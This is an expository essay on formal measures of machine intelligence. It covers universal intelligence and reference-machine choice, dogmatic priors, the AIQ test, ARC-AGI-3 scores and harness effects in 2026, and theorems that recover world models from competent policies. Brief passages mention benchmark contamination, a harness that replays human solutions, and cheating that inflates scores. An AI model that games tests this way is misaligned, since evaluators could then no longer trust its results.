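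This still leaves open which sets of environments win the vote. With environments as the voters, Alexander takes two requirements from election theory: if all voters agree, their preference prevails, and the result between two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. According to Arrow's impossibility theorem, if there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates (here "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal"), only a dictatorship satisfies both. A single environment would then decide everything, which would make a poor test because, for any agent in a deterministic environment, a policy that ignores its observations and replays the agent's actions earns exactly the same reward as that agent.

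With infinitely many voters, other solutions exist. Each is based on an ultrafilter, which is a collection of winning sets that obeys four rules:

- The empty set does not win.
- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
- The overlap of two winning sets also wins.
- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

An ultrafilter is "free" if no single environment can decide a comparison. The rules then imply that no finite set of environments can decide one either. So if each environment has one vote, the finitely many environments of up to 100 bits cannot decide any comparison, which fully answers Alexander's complaint about Υ.

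Alexander's method is poor at recognising breadth. Suppose that agent A does well in environments whose first observation is an even number, and agent B does well in the rest. A third agent waits for the first observation and then copies whichever of the two is suited to it. Alexander proves that every comparator of this kind rates the third agent as exactly equal to A or exactly equal to B, because one of the two halves must be a winning set and the other then makes no difference. Which half wins depends on the ultrafilter, so the arbitrary choice is now of an ultrafilter instead of a reference machine. Nobody can write this choice down, because logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but cannot be exhibited. Alexander accepts that his comparators are of purely theoretical use and may disagree with one another.

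### The search for a natural reference machine

One could object that the bad priors rely on contrived machines that nobody would use, and Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the universal prior respects both Occam's preference for simple hypotheses and Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the data. Genewein and colleagues likewise maintain that it is "not an arbitrary choice" but follows from first principles. These are good reasons to use some universal prior, but they don't rule out the dogmatic prior, which also keeps every hypothesis and favours short programs on its own machine.

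A more specific proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate an agreed machine, and be simulated by it, with a short additional program in each case. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because its machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. It doesn't rule out every dogmatic prior. At ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. The length of the program that the agreed machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends mainly on the complexity of the agreed machine and of the dogma, and "do nothing" is a very simple dogma. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that someone still has to choose the agreed machine.

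Averaging over universal machines only replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights over machines. Markus Müller tried to weight each machine by how easily the others simulate it, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the priors obtained by averaging over all universal machines, using weights that a program can approximate from below, are exactly those that single universal machines already provide.

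Ebtekar and colleagues reject an absolute measure of simplicity. They point out that one can present any prior as a preference for simplicity by choosing a code that gives short names to whatever the prior makes likely. They instead measure a program's length relative to everything the predictor already has access to, which they call its information vantage point. Another method can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the machine is arbitrary, at least for prediction. It doesn't solve the problem of untried actions, since a dogmatic agent may be very good at predicting everything it sees.

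Even if researchers agreed on a machine, other choices would still affect what an agent learns. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that applies a universal prior to its actions and observations together, as if one process generated both. In a simple environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which the variant never becomes permanently confident of this rule. Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 removes the failure, and the variant then learns every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. The sequences that cause the failure are not computable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one itself.

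The probabilities sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that theorists usually interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, and proposes treating it as ignorance about what comes next. This changes how the agent values its options, even if the reference machine stays the same.

### Weights taken from the actual world

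Legg and Veness also doubt that there is a canonical machine. They note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that can be described briefly using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments built on logical rules. They suggest that a complicated machine, if one is used, should resemble the real world, so that each challenge has about the weight it has in reality. A halfway option would build in three-dimensional space and elementary physics.

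This justifies the weights without relying on simplicity, so it avoids Dominitz and Manski's doubt about whether simple environments are more likely to be real. The measure could no longer be called universal, because a policy suited to a world with different physics would score badly. The choice also assumes that future problems will resemble past ones, which Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience alone cannot justify. These drawbacks are acceptable when comparing policies for use in this world. The larger difficulty is that such a machine is much harder to build than a simple one.

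Weighting environments realistically in the measure would not correct an agent's dogmatic prior. Legg and Veness expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they can first practise on sample environments. But an agent whose prior makes it always do nothing would also do nothing during practice, so it would never see what its other actions lead to unless something made it try them.

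### Smaller classes and longer runs

Restricting the class of environments can eliminate the danger. Leike and Hutter point to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which, roughly speaking, no action ever puts a state permanently out of reach. If the agent also looks further ahead over time, its value converges to the best attainable, whatever weights it started with. No environment in this class contains a hell, so a prior cannot make the agent act to avoid one. If the class may contain traps, even a mixture of ordinary Markov decision processes can be dogmatic.

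A small class of environments also allows Pareto optimality to exclude some policies, if the class omits enough of the buddy environments. However, omitting an environment is the same as giving it zero weight, so restricting the class answers the objections only for readers with independent reasons to think the omitted environments do not matter.

Long-run criteria such as asymptotic optimality need no weights. AIXI doesn't satisfy even weak asymptotic optimality, but BayesExp, a variant that explores more, satisfies it on any reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, which explores using randomly chosen hypotheses, as another remedy for bad priors. *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives a similar result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts the value of its own actions and takes the one with the highest prediction. Earlier work relied on unjustified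 assumptions to prove that Self-AIXI is optimal in the long run. The proof doesn't need these assumptions if the agent sometimes acts at random, but it then guarantees only that the agent comes within some margin of the best attainable value, and that margin depends on how often the agent explores.

This kind of exploration overcomes a dogmatic prior because the agent eventually takes the actions that the prior would otherwise keep it from taking. It can also be reckless, since according to Leike and Hutter, BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Υ also still depends on the choice of machine. Early rounds can determine most of a policy's Υ, so two policies that are both optimal in the long run can swap places in the Υ ranking when the machine changes.

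*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) leaves exploration to mentors, who occasionally take over from the agent. The expected share of time they are in control shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The agent itself does not experiment at random, but the performance guarantee still depends on how much weight its prior gives to the environment it is actually in.

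## Tests that score agents in unfamiliar environments

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly with any reference machine, but because Υ is a weighted average, one can estimate it by drawing environments at random with probabilities that match their weights and averaging the agent's scores. Legg and Veness used this idea to build a test based on Υ, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

### From the formula to AIQ

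Suppose coin flips determine each bit of a program. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of coming up and a particular 20-bit program about 1 in a million, so longer programs automatically count for less. Legg and Veness run the agent in each environment they draw and average the rewards without further weighting. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, so the weights differ somewhat from those of Υ, which depend only on the shortest program. But this method avoids searching for shortest programs. The C-test, an older test that did search for them, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

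The reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness add an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's actions. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second becomes the observation. A program of two symbols, one to read and one to write, returns the agent's action as the reward, so the highest-numbered action earns the highest reward.

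Some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness therefore discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a round, which removes about 10% of programs. Υ requires that total reward never exceed 1, but they cannot check this for an arbitrary program, so they drop the requirement and use runs of a fixed length instead.

Each program runs twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. In the reversed version of the two-symbol program, the lowest-numbered action earns the highest reward. Any policy that ignores its rewards, such as acting at random, gets an AIQ of zero because it behaves the same way in both versions, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. A policy must therefore respond to reward to get a positive AIQ, although it need not aim for reward.

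Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random acts at random. Freq ignores observations and usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) and Q(λ) are versions of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation. HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in that order, from Random lowest to MC-AIXI highest, as Legg and Veness had expected.

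In shorter runs every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others kept their order. Its model seems to take longer to learn, and attempts to make it score as well in short runs failed. The informal ranking of agents in *Universal Intelligence* therefore holds in long runs, but an agent with a richer model can fall behind when it has less time to learn. In a further experiment, simulating more futures before each move consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. In another, letting its model use a longer history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

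Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, enlarged the observations, swapped the order of observation and reward, discounted later rewards and raised the limit on computation. None of these changes to the machine altered the overall ranking. They are all small modifications of one machine, however, and Legg and Veness describe their result as a single data point. It is encouraging that the first machine they tried gave sensible results, but the experiment does not show how far the ranking would change on a machine with a very different structure.

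### People in random environments

In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test intended to assess people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrial life on one scale. It is adaptive, meaning an agent's results influence which environments come next. It is also an "anytime" test, meaning an examiner can stop it at any point, and the score becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

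Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, later compared people with a simple Q-learning program. The environments had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than the program.

Random patterns may suit a program better than a person, as Legg and Veness also suspect. With nine states and, say, three actions, a program can easily store a running estimate for each of the 27 combinations, while a person struggles to remember them. Knowledge of objects, space and other agents doesn't help people here, because the connections are arbitrary. This explanation is more likely than one that *Universal Intelligence* had left open, that people are less generally capable than they think.

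AIQ's environments have a similar problem. Legg and Veness found that programs of fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, and many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. Generating environments at random prevents a designer from favouring a particular agent, but it also removes most of the structure that makes prior knowledge useful. Such a test can therefore miss a large difference in real-world competence.

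In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber draw environments from a language for describing games. The agent first practises without being scored, then decides when to start the evaluation, after which it cannot return to practice. If practice counted towards the score, an agent might explore too cautiously and seem less capable than it is. If the score measured only improvement, an agent could raise it by deliberately playing badly at first.

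### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He argues that tests should measure this efficiency rather than performance alone, because a developer can often raise performance with more training or more built-in knowledge.

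Υ and Chollet's measure can rank the same agents differently. Suppose two agents behave identically from now on in every environment, but one needed a million practice games to reach that point and the other needed ten. They have the same Υ, which depends only on what the agents do, but Chollet's measure ranks the second far higher. Block's enormous lookup table can reach a near-perfect Υ by copying AIXI. It would score badly on Chollet's measure, which compares the skill an agent acquires with what it already contains, because all the table's answers were there from the start. A novice that improves quickly could rank above the table on that measure while having a much lower Υ.

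Chollet's measure accounts for an agent's prior knowledge and experience, which Υ leaves out, so it is not a property of the policy alone. Two copies of the same policy can score differently if their past experience differs. An examiner therefore needs to know what the agent has already encountered, but outsiders rarely know this about a large commercial model. Since a practical test cannot measure prior knowledge and experience directly, it has to limit how much they can help.

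### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released such a test in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a collection of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. The 25 public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026).

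The designers limit the value of prior knowledge by basing the games only on things that almost everyone understands, such as objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers also try to avoid games that resemble each other, to limit the value of experience. They test for this by treating two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test uses the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity to measure novelty.

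Besides the public games, there are 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them complete every level. The foundation therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person solves all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

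The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the typical successful first-time player (the median, or the upper of the two middle players) needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the player scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The score for the whole game is an average of the level scores weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10%. With the same number of actions as the human, it would have scored 40%.

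Two caps keep a lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The ratio h/a cannot exceed 1.15, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games.

Unlike the two-phase test with games, this method penalizes exploration, so each attempt counts against a policy that tries everything until something works. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the method, like Υ, does not penalize computation inside the agent. An agent may simulate a thousand moves and be penalized only for the one it makes.

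*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on an earlier competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are equivalent only for learning that begins with the first move. The score does not account for how much an agent practiced on similar games beforehand, and that prior practice is central to Chollet's definition.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best scores on the semi-private games rose very quickly in 2026:

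| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out the model's moves. The first figure comes from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*, the second from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the last two from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A score of 99.9% leaves later models almost no room to improve. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November 2026, with its rivals on ten benchmarks that do not include ARC-AGI-3.

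Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting. Once a frontier model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the foundation, which had expected even successful machines to need much more exploration than people.

It is unclear how much of the rise came from better learning within the games and how much from practice before them. The foundation believes that developers' models had absorbed a great deal of data from the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in an ARC puzzle although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. A developer could also generate huge numbers of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 to train on. Anthropic has not explained the jump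 by Opus 5, and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor. Such training would be acceptable to someone who wants to know what a policy can do now, but on Chollet's definition the same score would then demonstrate less intelligence.

Even without that doubt, the result covers a limited class of environments. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize states that Astra's score does not make it an artificial general intelligence. (Cheating can also inflate scores on tests of this kind, a problem for a later section.)

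### Where the policy ends and its scaffolding begins

Both September scores belong to the same model, Astra. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long. With reasoning effort set to "max", Astra scores 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra still scores 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

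OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined the problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see many of its past actions but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the foundation's results with Astra support it.

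The harness determines how much of the history reaches the model, so changing the harness changes the policy even when the model stays the same. Both of Astra's scores are correct, but each measures the model combined with a particular harness, so they are scores of two different policies. ARC Prize now reports results for the two harnesses separately because they measure different things.

Some harnesses, however, deserve less trust than others. To show this, the foundation published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Less extreme harnesses can also contain their designers' knowledge of particular games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% on the public games for Tycho,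 a system with custom scaffolding, but the official leaderboard excludes such results.

The Provider Adapter is a different case, since preserving reasoning and condensing a long record are useful for many tasks and don't supply solutions to the games. The foundation holds that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness. That condition is reasonable for comparing models but strange for judging general competence, because human testers remember what they were thinking on the previous move and would presumably do worse if they had to rely on written notes instead. The 62.7% score is therefore better for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way, and the 99.9% score is better evidence of what a system built on Astra can do in these games.

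The line between model and harness depends partly on when it is drawn. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will be built into models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers. A more stable approach is to count everything that runs without human help during the test as part of the policy, and then ask how much of it people designed with the test in mind.

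Some of what a policy knows can lie outside its neural network. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for recording objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in its notes. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with guards, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened. An examiner who looked for a model of the game only inside the network could miss part of it. A theorem that derives a world model from good performance would apply to the network, its notes and its programs together.

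## What pursuing many goals requires a policy to know

Researchers have long disagreed about whether competent behaviour requires a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that it does not. As Richens and colleagues summarise his view, the world is its own best model, and an agent can behave intelligently by perceiving and acting in a loop, with no explicit representation of its surroundings. The left-wall rule for mazes fits this view, because the walker only needs to feel the nearest wall. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had argued the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

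### The good regulator theorem and its repair

A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by the outcome's entropy, which is zero if the outcome never varies and grows as it becomes harder to predict. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises this entropy must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

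The interpretation is hard to defend. Suppose a greenhouse has a switch with three settings. "Heat" and "cool" each produce a temperature that varies with the weather, while "seal" keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A regulator that always chooses "seal" achieves zero entropy, so by this definition no regulator is better. But it takes the same action in all weather, so nobody could learn anything about the weather by studying its policy. Richens and colleagues raise the same objection and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

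John Wentworth proposed a fix in 2021. His regulator gets its information about the system early, must store whatever it will need in a memory, and learns only later which of many games it has to play. If any two different beliefs about the system call for different moves in at least one game, a regulator that plays every game optimally must have stored everything its early information implies about the system. In the greenhouse, a gardener who reads the forecast in the morning but learns only at noon whether to protect seedlings or save fuel can no longer ignore the weather. This is what Wentworth calls a "selection theorem", a result showing that any policy that performs well enough must have a certain property.

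### Goals, depth and competence

Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they put no condition on the policy's memory or on how it was built. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the policy sees the state and never randomises.

The simplest goals specify a set of acceptable states or actions and whether one of them must occur now, in the next step or eventually. A sequential goal combines several of these goals in a fixed order. If one of them requires a particular result in the next step, a single failure makes the whole sequence fail, and the policy can't try again. An either-or goal consists of several sequences, and the policy achieves it by completing any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its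 longest sequence.

For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The repair takes ten actions, each of which must have the right result, so this goal has a depth of ten. The robot should look for an engineer if the repair is likely to fail, and attempt the repair if engineers are hard to find. To choose well, the robot needs some knowledge of how likely each option is to succeed, and the proof uses this fact.

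A policy is competent up to depth n if, for every goal no deeper than n, it stays within the permitted failure rate δ, again measured against the best attainable chance of success. The definition requires nothing else of the policy. Richens and colleagues contrast this with classical theorems about rational agents, which require consistent preferences, and note that current systems don't have them.

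They define a world model as a set of estimates, one for each probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A representation of the current state alone, such as the position of the pieces on a board, would not qualify, because it doesn't predict what an action will do. Their theorem is that anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

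|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for every transition in the environment.

### Reading a probability from a policy's choices

The proof is a recipe for finding P. Suppose that a robot arm above a cup succeeds in gripping it with probability 0.7. An examiner who doesn't know this number wants to learn it from the arm's policy. The examiner sets an either-or goal with two options:

- Take action A first, then try the grip 100 times, with at most k successes.
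- Take action B first, then try the grip 100 times, with more than k successes.

A and B serve only as markers, and any two different actions will do. After the first action the policy has committed itself, because the other option is no longer available. It also has no further influence on the number of successes, since each grip works with probability 0.7 whatever happened before. All it has to do is return to the cup after each attempt. It can always manage this, because every state is reachable and the goal sets no time limit. The best attainable chance of success for each option is therefore the chance that 100 independent trials produce at most k successes, or more than k:

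| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 69 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 70 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 80 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An optimal policy starts with B for every k up to 69 and with A from 70 onwards. The examiner notes the switch at k = 70 and divides 70 by the 100 attempts to get 0.7.

The examiner gets nearly the same estimate from a competent but suboptimal policy. At δ = 0.1, the policy must still switch to A at exactly k = 70, because choosing A at k = 69 would give it only 82% of the best attainable chance, and it needs at least 90%. At δ = 0.5, it can first choose A anywhere from k = 68 to k = 72, so the estimate lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

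Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state produces the full world model. The procedure uses only the policy's first action, so the examiner never has to watch the policy pursue a goal. The examiner also doesn't have to test every k, and can find a switch among 100 attempts with about seven goals by halving the range each time.

### What the bound implies

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result, and the marker action adds one more, so a goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of 0.048 at this depth, although the actual error in the example is zero. The formula gives a loose upper bound because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and spread. Richens and colleagues show that for small δ and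 large n, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n.

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501, so making goals about ten times as deep cuts the permitted error to about a third.

Greater depth can also make up for poor performance. A policy with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best attainable chance of success, yet the formula gives it the same guarantee as a policy with δ = 0.1 if its goals are about nine times as deep. A δ of 0.9 is a stricter standard than it sounds because it applies to every goal. When the number of attempts is large, one option is almost certain to succeed and the other almost certain to fail, except for values of k close to the switch. Even a policy with δ = 0.9 must choose correctly whenever the options are this lopsided.

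The formula allows much larger relative errors for rare events. If P is 0.001, then at depth 501 and δ = 0.1 it allows an error of about 0.002, twice the probability itself. A competent policy may therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept this, and expect less capable policies to have sparse models that cover only the more common transitions. However, the procedure exactly recovers transitions that always or never happen, because a competent policy never chooses an option with no chance of success when the other option has some chance.

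The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small family of simple either-or goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why AI systems acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. To do well on a modest set of tasks, a policy must encode enough about the environment to determine, in principle, a good policy for any other task in it. But encoding the transition probabilities is different from being able to compute a plan from them.

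### Why one-step goals require no model

The formula gives no useful bound at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could give one. When goals are myopic, meaning that only the state immediately after the first action counts, even a policy that is optimal for all of them cannot be used to bound any individual transition probability.

When either of two levers may light a lamp, an optimal myopic policy pulls the one more likely to work. An examiner who sees it pull the left lever learns only that the left is at least as likely to work as the right. The probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, or equal at any value from 0 to 1. The policy thus depends on a ranking of actions, which someone could write down without knowing any of the probabilities.

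Deeper goals avoid this problem because they separate the choice from the event it concerns. In a myopic goal, the first action is also the one whose result counts, so the policy can only compare different actions. In the grip example, A and B both concern the same later grip. The policy chooses between them by comparing the chance of few successes with the chance of many, which depends on the actual value of P.

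### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. Their agents learned from records of 500 to 10,000 random actions. For each record length, they trained ten agents on different records, then used a simpler version of the procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

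More experience led to better models. For goals with a nominal depth of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 after 500 steps to 0.034 after 10,000. Deeper goals helped at first and then made little difference. After 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600.

The limit of 0.031 probably comes from errors in what the agents had learned. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps provide about 100 examples of each. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 examples typically leaves an error of about 0.03. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered the agents' own estimates almost perfectly, including their errors.

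Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1, and at δ = 1 the formula guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked because the agents' average performance was much better. As agents became able to handle deeper goals with an average shortfall of 4%, the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as in the formula.

However, each agent built an explicit model from its record and planned with it, although the recovery procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model known to exist. It provides no evidence about whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire an implicit one, which is the more interesting case for the dispute with Brooks.

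### Policies that randomise

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the theorem to policies that choose actions at random. Such a policy may choose A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so the examiner looks for the k at which A becomes more likely than B.

The extension requires δ to be less than 1/2. A policy that tosses a coin between A and B on every goal always achieves at least half of the best attainable chance, so it satisfies the condition at δ = 1/2 even though P can't be inferred from its first actions. For smaller δ, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the guarantee is weaker than for a policy that never randomises. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 250 attempts, the error can be up to about 0.046, compared with 0.033 without randomising. Cifuentes compares this with testing whether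 a number is prime. A fast randomised test uses only elementary facts about arithmetic, while the known efficient test without randomness depends on deeper mathematics. Randomising can likewise reduce, but not eliminate, what a policy needs to know about its environment.

### Simpler goals

Goals in the original proof have short descriptions but include a huge number of sequences. "At most 70 successes in 100 attempts" includes every sequence of successes and failures that fits, and the two options together cover all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for deterministic policies. One option requires r successes in a row and the other requires s failures in a row, so an optimal policy chooses the first option if Pʳ is larger than (1 − P)ˢ and the second if it is smaller.

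Suppose P = 0.3. One success has probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.343, and four have probability 0.240. An optimal policy therefore prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures. These two choices place P between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range, and the error shrinks on the order of (log n)/n, faster than the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

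Unlike the original goals, these can require a policy to choose between options that almost never succeed. In the original proof, the better option always succeeds with probability at least one half. With these goals and P = 0.3, 30 successes in a row have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 100 failures in a row about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. A policy that chose the successes would violate the condition at δ = 0.1, although nobody would ever see either option succeed. A policy could not learn the difference by practising such goals, and a test that counted successes could not detect it. The theorem is correct, but its precision for large n depends on the policy getting such choices right, which makes no practical difference.

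### Average instead of worst-case performance

Any real system would find it hard to satisfy a condition that must hold for every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces it with a condition on average regret. The environment is again fully observed, the policy may randomise, and the goals are again of the form "at most k" or "more than k". Regret here is the policy's shortfall from the best attainable chance of achieving a goal, as a fraction of that chance, and the average is taken over all transitions and all values of k.

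The argument starts with how much a wrong choice lowers the success rate. If the better option succeeds with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25, a policy that picks the worse option one time in ten succeeds 70% of the time. Its regret is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067. When the options are nearly equal, a wrong choice barely lowers the success rate, so low regret is weak evidence that the policy chooses correctly. But the options are nearly equal only for values of k near the switch, and these make up a shrinking share of all values as the number of attempts grows. For other values of k, low average regret means that the policy rarely chooses wrongly. Nayebi then estimates P by adding up, over all k, the probability that the policy chooses "more than k", subtracting one half and dividing by the number of attempts.

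The resulting bound on the average error has one term that shrinks as the number of attempts in the goals grows and another that doesn't, so it never falls below the average regret. With 1,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, the bound is about 0.085, apart from a small correction. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, by contrast, the error goes to zero as the goals get deeper, for any δ below 1.

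This difference arises because a policy that understands 98% of transitions perfectly and knows nothing about the other 2% can still have an average regret below 0.02, and no number of attempts will reveal what it never learned. Nayebi's result therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a policy which does well on average has an accurate model of most transitions. This claim is more realistic for trained systems, and it provides theoretical support for the experiment, in which the agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals.

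Other work from 2026 also concerns fully observed environments. Nayebi mentions *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, by Khetarpal and colleagues, and *Information-Theoretic Analysis of World Models in Optimal Reward Maximizers*, by Harwood, Faustino and Altair, as recent extensions that focus on recovering models explicitly.

### Containing a model and using one

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) warns that the term "world model" is ambiguous, because people use it for anything from video generators to policies that only implicitly capture how the world works. The theorem concerns the implicit kind, so saying that a policy "contains a world model" does not imply that it has a mechanism for simulating the future. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model exists in the policy, but not that the policy uses it for planning or anything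 else.

Someone who knows the transition probabilities could work out the right first action for each of the examiner's goals, and a route back to each state, and store them in a lookup table. The table would give the same answers as a planner, so the examiner would recover the same probabilities. Yet the table only stores actions, and nothing in it predicts or compares futures. Whether realistic limits on memory rule out such tables is a separate question.

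Cifuentes also observes that a policy can achieve the goals in the proof as well as possible by making the right first choice and then moving at random. Because there is no time limit, the policy will eventually return to the required state and take the required action there. These goals therefore require a policy only to judge which of two events is more likely, not to find or plan a good route. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might change this, and might also make his version of the theorem for hidden states false.

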